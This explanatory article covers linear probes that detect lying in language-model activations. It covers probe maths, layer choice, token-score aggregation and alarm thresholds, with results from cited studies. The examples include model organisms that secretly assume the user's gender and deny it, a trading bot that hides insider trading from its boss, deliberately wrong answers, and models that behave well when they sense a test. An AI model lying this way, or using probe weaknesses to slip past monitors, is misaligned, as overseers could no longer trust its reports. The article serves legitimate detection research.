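# Linear probes for detecting deception and other concepts in language-model activations: logistic-regression, multi-class and follow-up probes

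## Activations, probes and what counts as a lie

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a neural network computes on its way to an output and estimates from them whether a concept is present. In a language model, the concept might be whether a sentence is true, or whether the model is lying to the user. Lying gets particular attention in AI safety because a working lie detector would help people audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026, *Did you lie?*). A probe's formula is simple, but it is much harder to work out what the probe actually detects.

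### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

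Modern language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. If x₀ is a token's starting vector and o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, the vector after layer ℓ is

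x_ℓ = x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

An activation is the vector the model has computed for one token at one layer. Lie probes usually take theirs from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, one of which, Llama 2 7B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A 20-token reply therefore yields 640 activations to choose from, or about 2.6 million numbers.

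Elhage and colleagues also note that each layer takes its input from the residual stream by linear projection, which means it computes weighted sums of the numbers there. This is a decent reason to expect that researchers can use weighted sums to extract information too. Linear projection also means that individual numbers in the vector need not represent anything on their own. If the model represents a concept, it is more likely to do so as a direction, which is a particular combination of many of the numbers.

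### What goes into a probe and what comes out

The basic probe takes one activation h. It has one weight for each number in h, which together make up the vector w, and a constant b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation had only three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), and that the weights were (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) with b = −0.3. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.2, so p = σ(1.2), or about 0.77. This is logistic regression. Training it means finding the w and b that raise p on examples labeled "lie" and lower it on the others. The meaning of 0.77 depends on those examples, so it is not necessarily a 77% chance that the language model is lying.

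In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) wrote the probe for several classes as softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights per class and softmax turns the resulting totals into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting this probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Training the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

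Researchers have since built larger detectors, also called probes, that take in many layers and tokens at once. Some of these are small neural networks.

### Why read activations when the text is there

Sometimes the text of a reply doesn't show whether the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some bad behaviour so that researchers can test detectors on them. One of theirs, based on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, assumes that its user is female and keeps this secret. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used the feminine forms "je suis allée" and "contente". When the user asked directly whether it believed she was male or female, it replied that it had no information about her gender, which is roughly what an ordinary assistant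 would truthfully say.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, only one of which is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe that read the activations flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the honest ones, so something in the activations separated the two cases when the visible replies could not. However, the probe was a small transformer spanning several layers, much more complex than the one-line formula above, and two models with different training could differ in ways unrelated to lying.

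An alternative to probing is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they reply. In the French example, the model wrote there that it knew the user was female and should deny it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think labels taken from such text are sound for current models but problematic as a long-term solution. The text does not always reflect the computation behind the reply, and a more capable model might learn to leave out evidence of deception. Probes can also save compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that running their strongest probes takes orders of magnitude less compute than having a second language model read every transcript.

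Activations aren't the right tool for every kind of misleading output. Smith and colleagues give the example of flattery, which can harm users but which developers can measure in the text and reduce through ordinary training. They most want a detector for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, since such a model would defeat that approach.

### False statements, lies and deception

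Smith and colleagues discuss a scenario, used by several research groups, in which a model plays a trading bot that receives a tip about a company and trades on it against the rules. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information. A few variations on the bot's reply show distinctions that people don't usually make when they talk about "lying".

If the bot quotes the wrong share price because its data feed was wrong, it has made a *false statement*, not told a lie. Models often make false statements because they hallucinate or their training data is out of date. Prompts can also cause them. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They conclude that the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

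Suppose the bot denies having had a tip that is in its own message history. This is a *knowing falsehood*, a statement the model makes while believing it false. If the bot denies it to keep the boss from finding out, there is also *deceptive intent*. Knowing falsehoods occur without deceptive intent more often than one might expect. An actor on stage, for example, says things he knows are false without trying to deceive the audience. Smith and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then added that it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to fool the user probably wouldn't have admitted.

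A model can also mislead without intent when its behaviour is closer to a reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent thinks. They count only the bluff as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some goal. A model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like the opossum than the poker player.

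Finally, the bot might tell a *misleading truth*, such as "I had been following that stock for weeks", which is accurate but gives the boss the wrong idea. The definitions in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* class this as deception, along with deliberately withholding information, and reserve "lie" for a statement the speaker believes is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* also rules out lying by omission, because a lie needs a statement. Philosophers disagree about intent. According to *Lying and Deception*, the standard definition requires that the speaker disbelieve the statement and intend to deceive, but several recent writers drop the second requirement.

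Most of the newer probe research also leaves out intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues target knowing falsehoods and explicitly exclude deceptive intent and misleading truths. Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it false, and acknowledge that ordinary usage would usually require intent as well. The two definitions differ slightly when a model says something true that it believes is false. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" when told to lie, Hollinsworth and colleagues would count the answer as a knowing falsehood, because their definition allows the statement to happen to be true. Cooney and colleagues' definition, read literally, would not count it as a lie. Both definitions depend on what the model believes, which researchers can only establish indirectly, from evidence in the conversation,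 the model's answers when nothing pushes it to lie, or its training.

Knowing falsehood is a practical target for a detector because examples are much easier to produce than examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues also argue that a model must be able to state falsehoods knowingly in order to deceive at all. However, even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods might flag the actor, and it would miss the bot's remark about following the stock. As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model further questions and running the detector on its answers. A bot that misled its boss with a true statement would then have to admit it or lie outright.

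### Scoring a probe

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. The table shows ten replies with invented scores and uses a threshold of 0.60. Four of the replies are deceptive.

| Reply | Actual label | Probe score | Flagged at 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 0.92 | yes |
| B | deceptive | 0.81 | yes |
| C | honest | 0.74 | yes |
| D | deceptive | 0.63 | yes |
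| E | honest | 0.55 | no |
| F | honest | 0.41 | no |
| G | deceptive | 0.38 | no |
| H | honest | 0.22 | no |
| I | honest | 0.15 | no |
| J | honest | 0.07 | no |

The *true positive rate* is the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest replies that it flags, here 1 of 6, or about 0.17. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the shares of deceptive and honest replies that it classifies correctly, here (3/4 + 5/6) / 2, or about 0.79. Plain accuracy is similar here, at 0.80, but it depends on the mix of honest and deceptive replies. A detector that never flagged anything would have a plain accuracy of 0.60 on these replies and 0.90 if nine in ten were honest. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the chance level, in both cases.

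*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random deceptive reply scores above a random honest one, with ties counting half. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B each score above all six honest replies, D scores above five and G above three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Chance level is again 0.5.

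AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a badly chosen threshold makes the probe useless. If the threshold in the table is raised to 0.95, the probe flags nothing and balanced accuracy drops to 0.50, but AUROC stays at 0.83. Cooney and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested probes on their model organisms with thresholds they had set on unrelated, ordinary text. A probe of the kind that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced in 2025 had a median AUROC of 0.75 and a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. A different probe, which reads the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied, had the same median AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

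### From image classifiers to lie detection

Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016 to study image models. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they measured. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify a language model's knowledge, as distinct from its outputs, without using labels. They fed the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and searched for a direction in its activations that gave each version a probability of being true, with the two probabilities confident and adding up to 1. Across five models this reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the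 researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of their method stayed high. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the risk that a search without labels may find some other prominent feature instead of knowledge.

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labelled true or false. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, with average accuracies of 71% to 83% depending on the model. Other researchers soon found that these classifiers did poorly on sentences containing "not". In response, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler and cleaner sentences and found directions that separated true from false in Llama 2 models. These directions carried over better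 from one type of sentence to another in larger models. For example, statements that one number is larger than another and statements that it is smaller separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The labels in all of this work recorded whether a sentence was true or an answer correct, so the data didn't need to include anyone lying. Apollo Research's 2025 study instead tried to detect whether the speaker was being deceptive. According to Cooney and colleagues, the team trained linear probes on pairs of prompts, one calling for honesty and the other for deception. They then tested such probes on lies told during a task, including, as Smith and colleagues report, the insider-trading scenario. Smith and colleagues are not sure how much that scenario proves, because the instructions give the model an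 elaborate persona as a trading bot named Alpha, and it may just be playing the part.

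## Training a logistic-regression probe on honest and deceptive examples

Apollo Research's 2025 recipe, which uses paired honest and deceptive prompts, is a common starting point for lie probes, and several groups have rebuilt it. An *Apollo probe* reads a single layer of the model and scores a reply by averaging over its tokens. The training text consists of ordinary facts, and only the instructions before them change, so researchers don't have to find examples of the model lying before they train the probe.

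### Building the examples

Cooney and colleagues reimplemented the recipe with short factual statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. If one statement were "Photosynthesis allows plants to make sugar from light, water and carbon dioxide", they would drop the last five words, leaving "Photosynthesis allows plants to make sugar from". They give the model each shortened statement twice as the start of its own reply, once after a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) calling for honesty and once after one calling for deception. This makes a *contrast pair*, two examples meant to differ only in the concept the probe should learn.

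The fragment is a *prefill*, text that someone else has put into the model's reply, and the model computes activations as it processes it. Cooney and colleagues kept the activations for the last five tokens at one layer. If every word were one token, those tokens would be "plants to make sugar from". Each token counts as a separate example, so one statement yields five vectors labelled "honest" and five labelled "deceptive". A direction found in one model generally means nothing in another, so the researchers fitted a new probe for every model they tested, including each model organism, rather than reusing the probe from the model that the organism was built on.

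Because of the cut, the probe gets no activations from the end of a statement. At "sugar from", the sentence isn't yet true or false, and the words are the same in both halves of the pair, so the probe can't use the sentence's wording or truth to predict the label. Any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the system prompt, which affects those tokens through attention.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a close variant with 306 contrast pairs, which uses every token of the fact except the last five. The cut is meant to leave a difference that captures the model's "intent" to continue truthfully or deceptively. All the facts in that dataset are true, so without the cut the probe would also have trained on truthful endings labeled "deceptive". Marks and Tegmark found a different problem when they read activations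 at the final word of a statement instead of the punctuation after it. The biggest differences sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

The activations left after the cut may not represent intent. An activation at "from" might contain a plan to finish the sentence falsely, or it might only reflect that the prompt asked for deception. The cut can't separate these possibilities, because the prompt differs in every pair.

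In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instead had Gemma 3 models write complete answers under honest or deceptive system prompts, and trained probes on the activations at the last token because the model has fully committed to its strategy by then. These examples are closer to what a lie detector would be used on. But the honest and deceptive answers differ in wording, so a probe can learn differences in style instead of deception.

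The wording of the instructions also matters. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a search over several pairs of instructions, such as "You are an honest AI assistant" and "You are a deceptive AI assistant". The best pair differed between two models of the same Qwen3 family. Cooney and colleagues replaced their training pairs with a more varied set by Natarajan and colleagues, then tested the probes on models that had been told to lie about trivia. Median balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.81, but the scores for individual models changed a lot. Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 0.84 to 0.92, while the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82. I wouldn't read much into one model's score with one set of pairs.

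### Fitting the weights

Each vector h now has a label y, which is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. The probe computes p = σ(w · h + b) as before, and the sum inside the brackets is the *logit*. Suppose activations had only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For h = (1.2, 0.3), the logit is 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, which gives p = 0.83. For h = (0.1, 0.8), it is 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.1, which gives p = 0.25. When the logit is zero, p = 0.5, and here that happens along the line 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5. With thousands of numbers per activation, the arithmetic is the same, but the line becomes a flat surface in a high-dimensional space.

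Training looks for the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum over examples is the *cross-entropy loss*. The term after it is the *L2 penalty*, in which ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how much they count. (Two of the papers that give the formula print the cross-entropy without its minus sign while still asking for the minimum. Taken literally, that would select the worst possible probe.)

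If (1.2, 0.3) came from a deceptive prompt, it adds about 0.18 to the cross-entropy. If (0.1, 0.8) came from an honest prompt, it adds about 0.29, but if it came from a deceptive one, it adds 1.39. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the cross-entropy, and they also have the most influence on training. Leaving the penalty aside, each example moves w in proportion to (y − p)h, so a deceptive activation that currently gets p = 0.25 moves the weights towards itself more than four times as far as the same activation would at p = 0.83.

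The penalty is needed because minimizing cross-entropy alone can make a probe more and more confident. Suppose the two vectors above are the whole training set and both are on the correct side of the line. Doubling w and b leaves the line in place, but the probabilities become 0.96 and 0.10 and the cross-entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.15. Every further doubling lowers it again. With λ = 0.1, however, the first doubling raises the penalty from 0.25 to 1.00, so the total rises from 0.72 to 1.15.

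This problem arises whenever a flat surface can separate the two classes perfectly, which is very easy with real activations. A linear classifier can fit *any* labelling of n points in n − 1 or more dimensions, unless the points line up in some special way. Kumar trained on 1,200 examples, 60% of his main dataset of 2,000, and each Gemma 3 27B activation has 5,376 numbers, so a probe could fit those examples perfectly even if the labels were random. Taking several tokens from each statement adds examples, but tokens from the same sentence resemble each other, so they help less than the same number of unrelated examples would.

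Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore almost no evidence that a probe works, and infinitely many directions would achieve it. The penalty on large weights determines which one is chosen. It steers the probe towards patterns that many examples share, because fitting the quirks of individual examples would require extra weight. Held-out data is still necessary to test whether the shared pattern holds on new examples.

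The penalty has no standard strength. The reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used λ = 10 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the variant in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* used λ = 1,000. Kumar chose among four values by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training data and keeping the value that worked best on the held-out data. These settings aren't directly comparable because the effect of a given λ depends on the number of examples and how large the activations are.

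For the same reason, researchers usually normalise activations before fitting. A common way is to replace each number hᵢ with

zᵢ = (hᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where mᵢ and sᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the training examples. Without this step, a number that typically varies by 100 needs only a tiny weight to affect the logit, while one that varies by 1 needs a weight a hundred times larger and incurs a much larger penalty. The probe would then favour the first number simply because of its scale. Normalising removes that advantage. The probe remains linear, since dividing each weight by sᵢ and adjusting b gives an equivalent probe for the original activations.

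The probe must standardize activations from new text using the means and standard deviations from training. If the new text is very different from the training text, such as code instead of short facts, its average activation may be far from the training mean. This can shift all the scores up or down together, which could make a fixed threshold useless even if the AUROC within the new text stayed the same.

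### Logistic regression and the difference of means

There is a simpler way to get a direction. Average all the deceptive activations, average all the honest ones, and subtract:

w = μ_deceptive − μ_honest

Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe, and other researchers call it a difference-of-means probe. It has no penalty to tune and needs no optimiser. One might expect it to find roughly the same direction as logistic regression, but the two can disagree badly, as four invented activations show:

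| Activation (h₁, h₂) | Label | Difference-of-means score (h₁) | Logistic-regression score (h₁ − h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | deceptive | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | deceptive | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | honest | 1 | −1 |
| (−3, −2) | honest | −3 | −1 |

The deceptive activations average (1, 0) and the honest ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along h₁ and has no h₂ component. A probe using this direction with a threshold at zero misclassifies two of the four examples. Logistic regression without a penalty converges toward the direction (1, −1), which gives the widest possible gap between the classes, and classifies all four correctly.

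The number h₂ has the same average in both classes, so on its own it contains no information about deception. It is useful because some other feature, perhaps how formal the text is, moves h₁ and h₂ up and down together, and subtracting h₂ cancels that feature out. Marks and Tegmark describe the general case, in which the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't at right angles to it. Logistic regression then tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the other feature.

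Which direction is better depends on what the probe is for. The tilted direction from logistic regression classifies better as long as the unrelated feature behaves as it did in training. If formality changes only h₂ in some new text, a formal deceptive reply might land at (1, 2), where logistic regression gives −1 and misclassifies it as honest. The difference of means gives 1 and correctly classifies it as deceptive. For finding the direction the model uses for a concept, the difference of means is arguably the better guess. When Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along the directions from both methods, the difference-of-means direction changed the model's answers more in seven of eight comparisons.

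The two methods agree when variation within each class is the same in every direction, because then there is nothing to gain by tilting. More generally, if both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together, Marks and Tegmark show that logistic regression finds the direction

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_deceptive − μ_honest)

This is the difference of means with a correction for correlated features, which statisticians have known since the 1930s as linear discriminant analysis. It is equivalent to *whitening* the activations (rescaling and recombining their numbers until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance) and then taking the difference of means. Dividing each number by its standard deviation equalises the scales but doesn't remove the correlations. When there are more dimensions than examples, however, the covariance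 matrix Σ estimated from the data has no inverse, so the full correction needs regularisation too.

The L2 penalty also links logistic regression to the difference of means. When λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero and every example gets a probability near one half. Training then adds deceptive activations to w and subtracts honest ones, all scaled by about the same amount. If the classes are equally large, w points along the difference of means. In the table above, a strong enough penalty would turn the logistic-regression direction from (1, −1) back towards (1, 0). A heavily penalised logistic regression might therefore be more like a difference-of-means probe than like a lightly penalised logistic regression.

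Logistic regression tends to be somewhat more accurate than the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means did worse on Llama 2 7B and about equally well on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of probe to recognise correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, logistic regression reached 82.3% and the difference of means 77.1%. On eight other datasets, they averaged 54.4% and 50.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 63.3% on those datasets, so the probes' failure to transfer mattered much more than the choice between them.

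In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the two methods on actual lies. They trained probes on truthful and deceptive replies, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, and tested them on four kinds of lie from the Liars' Bench benchmark. The table gives the AUROC a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Lie | Logistic regression, 20% depth | Logistic regression, 66% depth | Difference of means, 20% depth | Difference of means, 66% depth |
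|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Logistic regression does better than the difference of means in four of the eight comparisons and ties in two. The difference of means does better only in the other two, where both probes are below chance and so tend to score honest replies above deceptive ones. This is decent evidence for using logistic regression as the default classifier. It doesn't show that logistic regression finds a general signal of lying, since the same probe's results range from 0.13 to 0.84 depending on the kind of lie.

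### Choosing a layer

An Apollo probe uses activations from one layer. An obvious way to choose that layer is to train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. Kumar did this for four sizes of Gemma 3, using factual questions with honest or deceptive system prompts.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Numbers per activation | Best layer after the first 30% | AUROC at that layer | Peak over all layers (95% interval) |
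|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 8 | 0.999 | 13 (7 to 25) |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 33 | 0.998 | 6 (1 to 32) |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 23 | 0.999 | 31 (18 to 47) |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 27 | 1.000 | 26 (9 to 61) |

Which layer scored best is mostly a matter of noise, because AUROC was above 0.996 at every layer beyond the first 30%. The best layer was near the end of the 4B model but less than halfway through the 27B model. The last column gives intervals for its position, which Kumar obtained by repeatedly resampling the data and finding the peak again. For the 4B model, the peak could fall almost anywhere. Other researchers have suggested that deception is easiest to detect about two-thirds of the way through a model. Kumar's intervals are compatible with that, but they are too wide to provide much of a test.

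Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers from the selection because the probes did suspiciously well there. Probes on all four models exceeded an AUROC of 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of layers, which is early for a model to have computed a deceptive answer. For comparison, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports how well probes on the older Gemma 2 9B could tell true from false under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. Within each prompt type, the probes couldn't use the instructions to tell true from false. Logistic regression stayed within about a percentage point of 50% in the first six layers, then reached 64% to 71% at layer 22 and 72% to 78% at layer 32.

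The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that early-layer probes on Kumar's data detect the system prompt, which is available from the beginning, rather than anything about the truth of the answer. Skipping the early layers is a sensible precaution but doesn't rule this out. Layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so a probe at layer 27 may well use the same trace of the prompt as a probe at layer 5.

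Layers that score equally well on the training task can also perform very differently on other data. Kumar tested his Gemma 3 27B probe on answers in eight unusual styles, such as those of a pirate or a robot. At layer 27, the average AUROC was 0.485, no better than guessing. In a later experiment, he repeated the layer selection and got layer 34, where a probe trained on the same plain data averaged about 0.92 on the same styles. He attributes the difference to the layer. I'm not sure this is the full explanation, because the 4B model's average also differed between the two experiments (0.76 and 0.91), and he doesn't mention a change of layer there. If he is right about the 27B model, though, layer 27 was a bad choice despite its near-perfect score on the original data.

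*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports an even larger swing between layers. On one test, a probe trained on honest and deceptive instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20, 0.936 at layer 40 and 0.828 at layer 44. At layer 20, it scored honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones almost nine times out of ten.

Marks and Tegmark's work suggests how a direction might reverse like this. In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, while the same statements with "not" separated along the opposite direction. The two directions were roughly at right angles in somewhat later layers and lined up in later layers still. They think the early layers may represent something like how closely two words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are associated both in the true statement that Paris is in France and in the false statement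 that it is not. A probe trained at such a layer would work well on one type of sentence and be systematically wrong on the other.

Probing a deeper layer doesn't reliably improve detection. Moustafa and colleagues found that moving the logistic-regression probe from 20% to 66% depth helped with lies about the model itself and about the user's gender, but lowered AUROC from 0.64 to 0.31 for wrong answers about dangerous knowledge. They suggest that lies told under pressure to avoid harm are entangled with the model's safety training, and that deeper layers may lose surface features the probe relies on. They didn't test this explanation, and they compared only two depths, so they can't say where the change happens.

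Researchers therefore have to choose the best layer using data that resembles the lies they hope to catch, which partly undoes the advantage of training the probe without such data. The variant in *Strategic Dishonesty* used a separate dataset of honest and deceptive examples to choose the layer. Cooney and colleagues used about 3,000 examples of models answering trivia questions honestly or falsely on instruction. The task was the same as in their main test, but the prompts and questions were different. They trained the probe's weights only on truncated facts but used examples of instructed lies to choose its settings.

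Besides searching for the best layer, Cooney and colleagues, where applicable, compared three types of classifier (logistic regression, difference of means and a small two-layer neural network) and tuned settings such as the strength of the penalty. They report the best classifier's results as "Apollo", whichever type it was. Their median balanced accuracy of 0.84 on prompted lies is therefore a result for the whole procedure, and may include models where the best classifier was difference of means or the neural network, which is not a linear probe.

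## Turning probe scores into alarms

An Apollo probe scores each token, but an alarm applies to a whole reply. Cooney and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over the reply's tokens, leaving out any reasoning text. To set the threshold, they run the probe on replies to Alpaca, a public set of ordinary chatbot requests, and choose the score that 1% of those replies exceed. They then flag every reply in the test that scores above the threshold.

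If a reply has n tokens with activations h₁ to h_n, its score is

s = (1/n) Σ (w · h_t + b)

and the threshold τ is the 99th percentile of s over the Alpaca replies. Suppose τ is 0.8 and the four tokens of a short reply score 0.2, −0.4, 1.5 and 0.7. Their average is 0.5, so the probe doesn't flag the reply, even though one token is well above the threshold.

The formula averages logits, and averaging probabilities instead can change the verdict. If one token has a logit of 10 and nine others have −1, the average logit is 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.52. The average of the ten probabilities is only 0.34, because a single token can't contribute more than 1 to their sum.

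### Average, maximum or last token

Averaging token scores works well when the evidence runs through the whole reply, but it can miss a short lie in a long reply. Suppose honest tokens score −1 and a lie is five tokens that score 4 each. A 20-token reply containing the lie averages 0.25, but a 200-token reply containing it averages −0.875, barely above an honest reply's −1. The maximum is 4 in both cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were trained on short prompts and had trouble with long ones, where versions that used a maximum did better than versions that used an average.

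The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a long reply has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one in a thousand honest tokens scores above the threshold, and their scores are independent, an honest reply has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm at 20 tokens, 18% at 200 and 86% at 2,000. A threshold set on short replies could therefore raise too many false alarms on long ones to be useful.

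One compromise is to average over each short run of neighbouring tokens and take the highest of these averages. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that takes a weighted average of the runs instead of keeping only the highest. Another option is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

s = Σ a_t (v · h_t), where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_u exp(q · h_u)

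Training finds both q, which determines the weights, and v, which determines the scores. This probe is not linear, because the weights also depend on the activations. Kramár and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of combining token scores in probes that detect conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. The plain average, the attention probe and an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens did best, while using only the last token consistently did poorly. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Single words could still mislead the attention probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers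 removed the word "emergency".

The evidence for deception is more mixed. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on Apollo-style pairs and tested them on two other sets of honest and deceptive replies. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722 when it averaged over tokens and 0.571 when it used only the last one. However, a difference-of-means probe that used only the last token had the second-highest AUROC, 0.696. For sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim, using only the last token worked better than averaging. The sycophancy replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words, so averaging diluted the difference.

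The best method therefore depends on how the probe was trained and on where the evidence is, which nobody knows in advance for a real lie. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the highest score. Keeping the highest score did worse than reading only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. The paper notes that a direction fitted on all the tokens might have done better. It is probably safest to read a probe at the same kind of position it was trained on.

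### A percentile of what?

The threshold also depends on whether the percentile is taken over tokens or replies. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the Apollo probe, they could match its published performance only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The published method averages each reply's token scores and then takes the 99th percentile over replies. The code instead pools the token scores from all the calibration replies and takes the 99th percentile of those. Correcting the threshold lowered the true positive rate from 96% to 73.2% on Roleplaying, a set of scenarios that give the model a character with a reason to lie.

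An invented set of 1,000 calibration replies shows how the two rules can come apart:

| | Long replies | Short replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 980 | 20 |
| Tokens in each | 100 | 2 |
| Score of every token | 0.10 | 0.80 in the first reply, 0.81 in the second, up to 0.99 |
| Share of all replies | 98% | 2% |
| Share of all tokens | 99.96% | 0.04% |

The 99th percentile over replies falls between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, at about 0.895, and a threshold there flags ten replies, the intended 1%. The short replies contribute only 40 of the 98,040 tokens, so the 99th percentile over tokens is 0.10, and a threshold there flags all 20 short replies, or 2% of replies. A deceptive reply that averages 0.5 would set off the alarm under the token rule but not under the reply rule. Correcting the code would then lower the true positive rate, as it did for Apollo.

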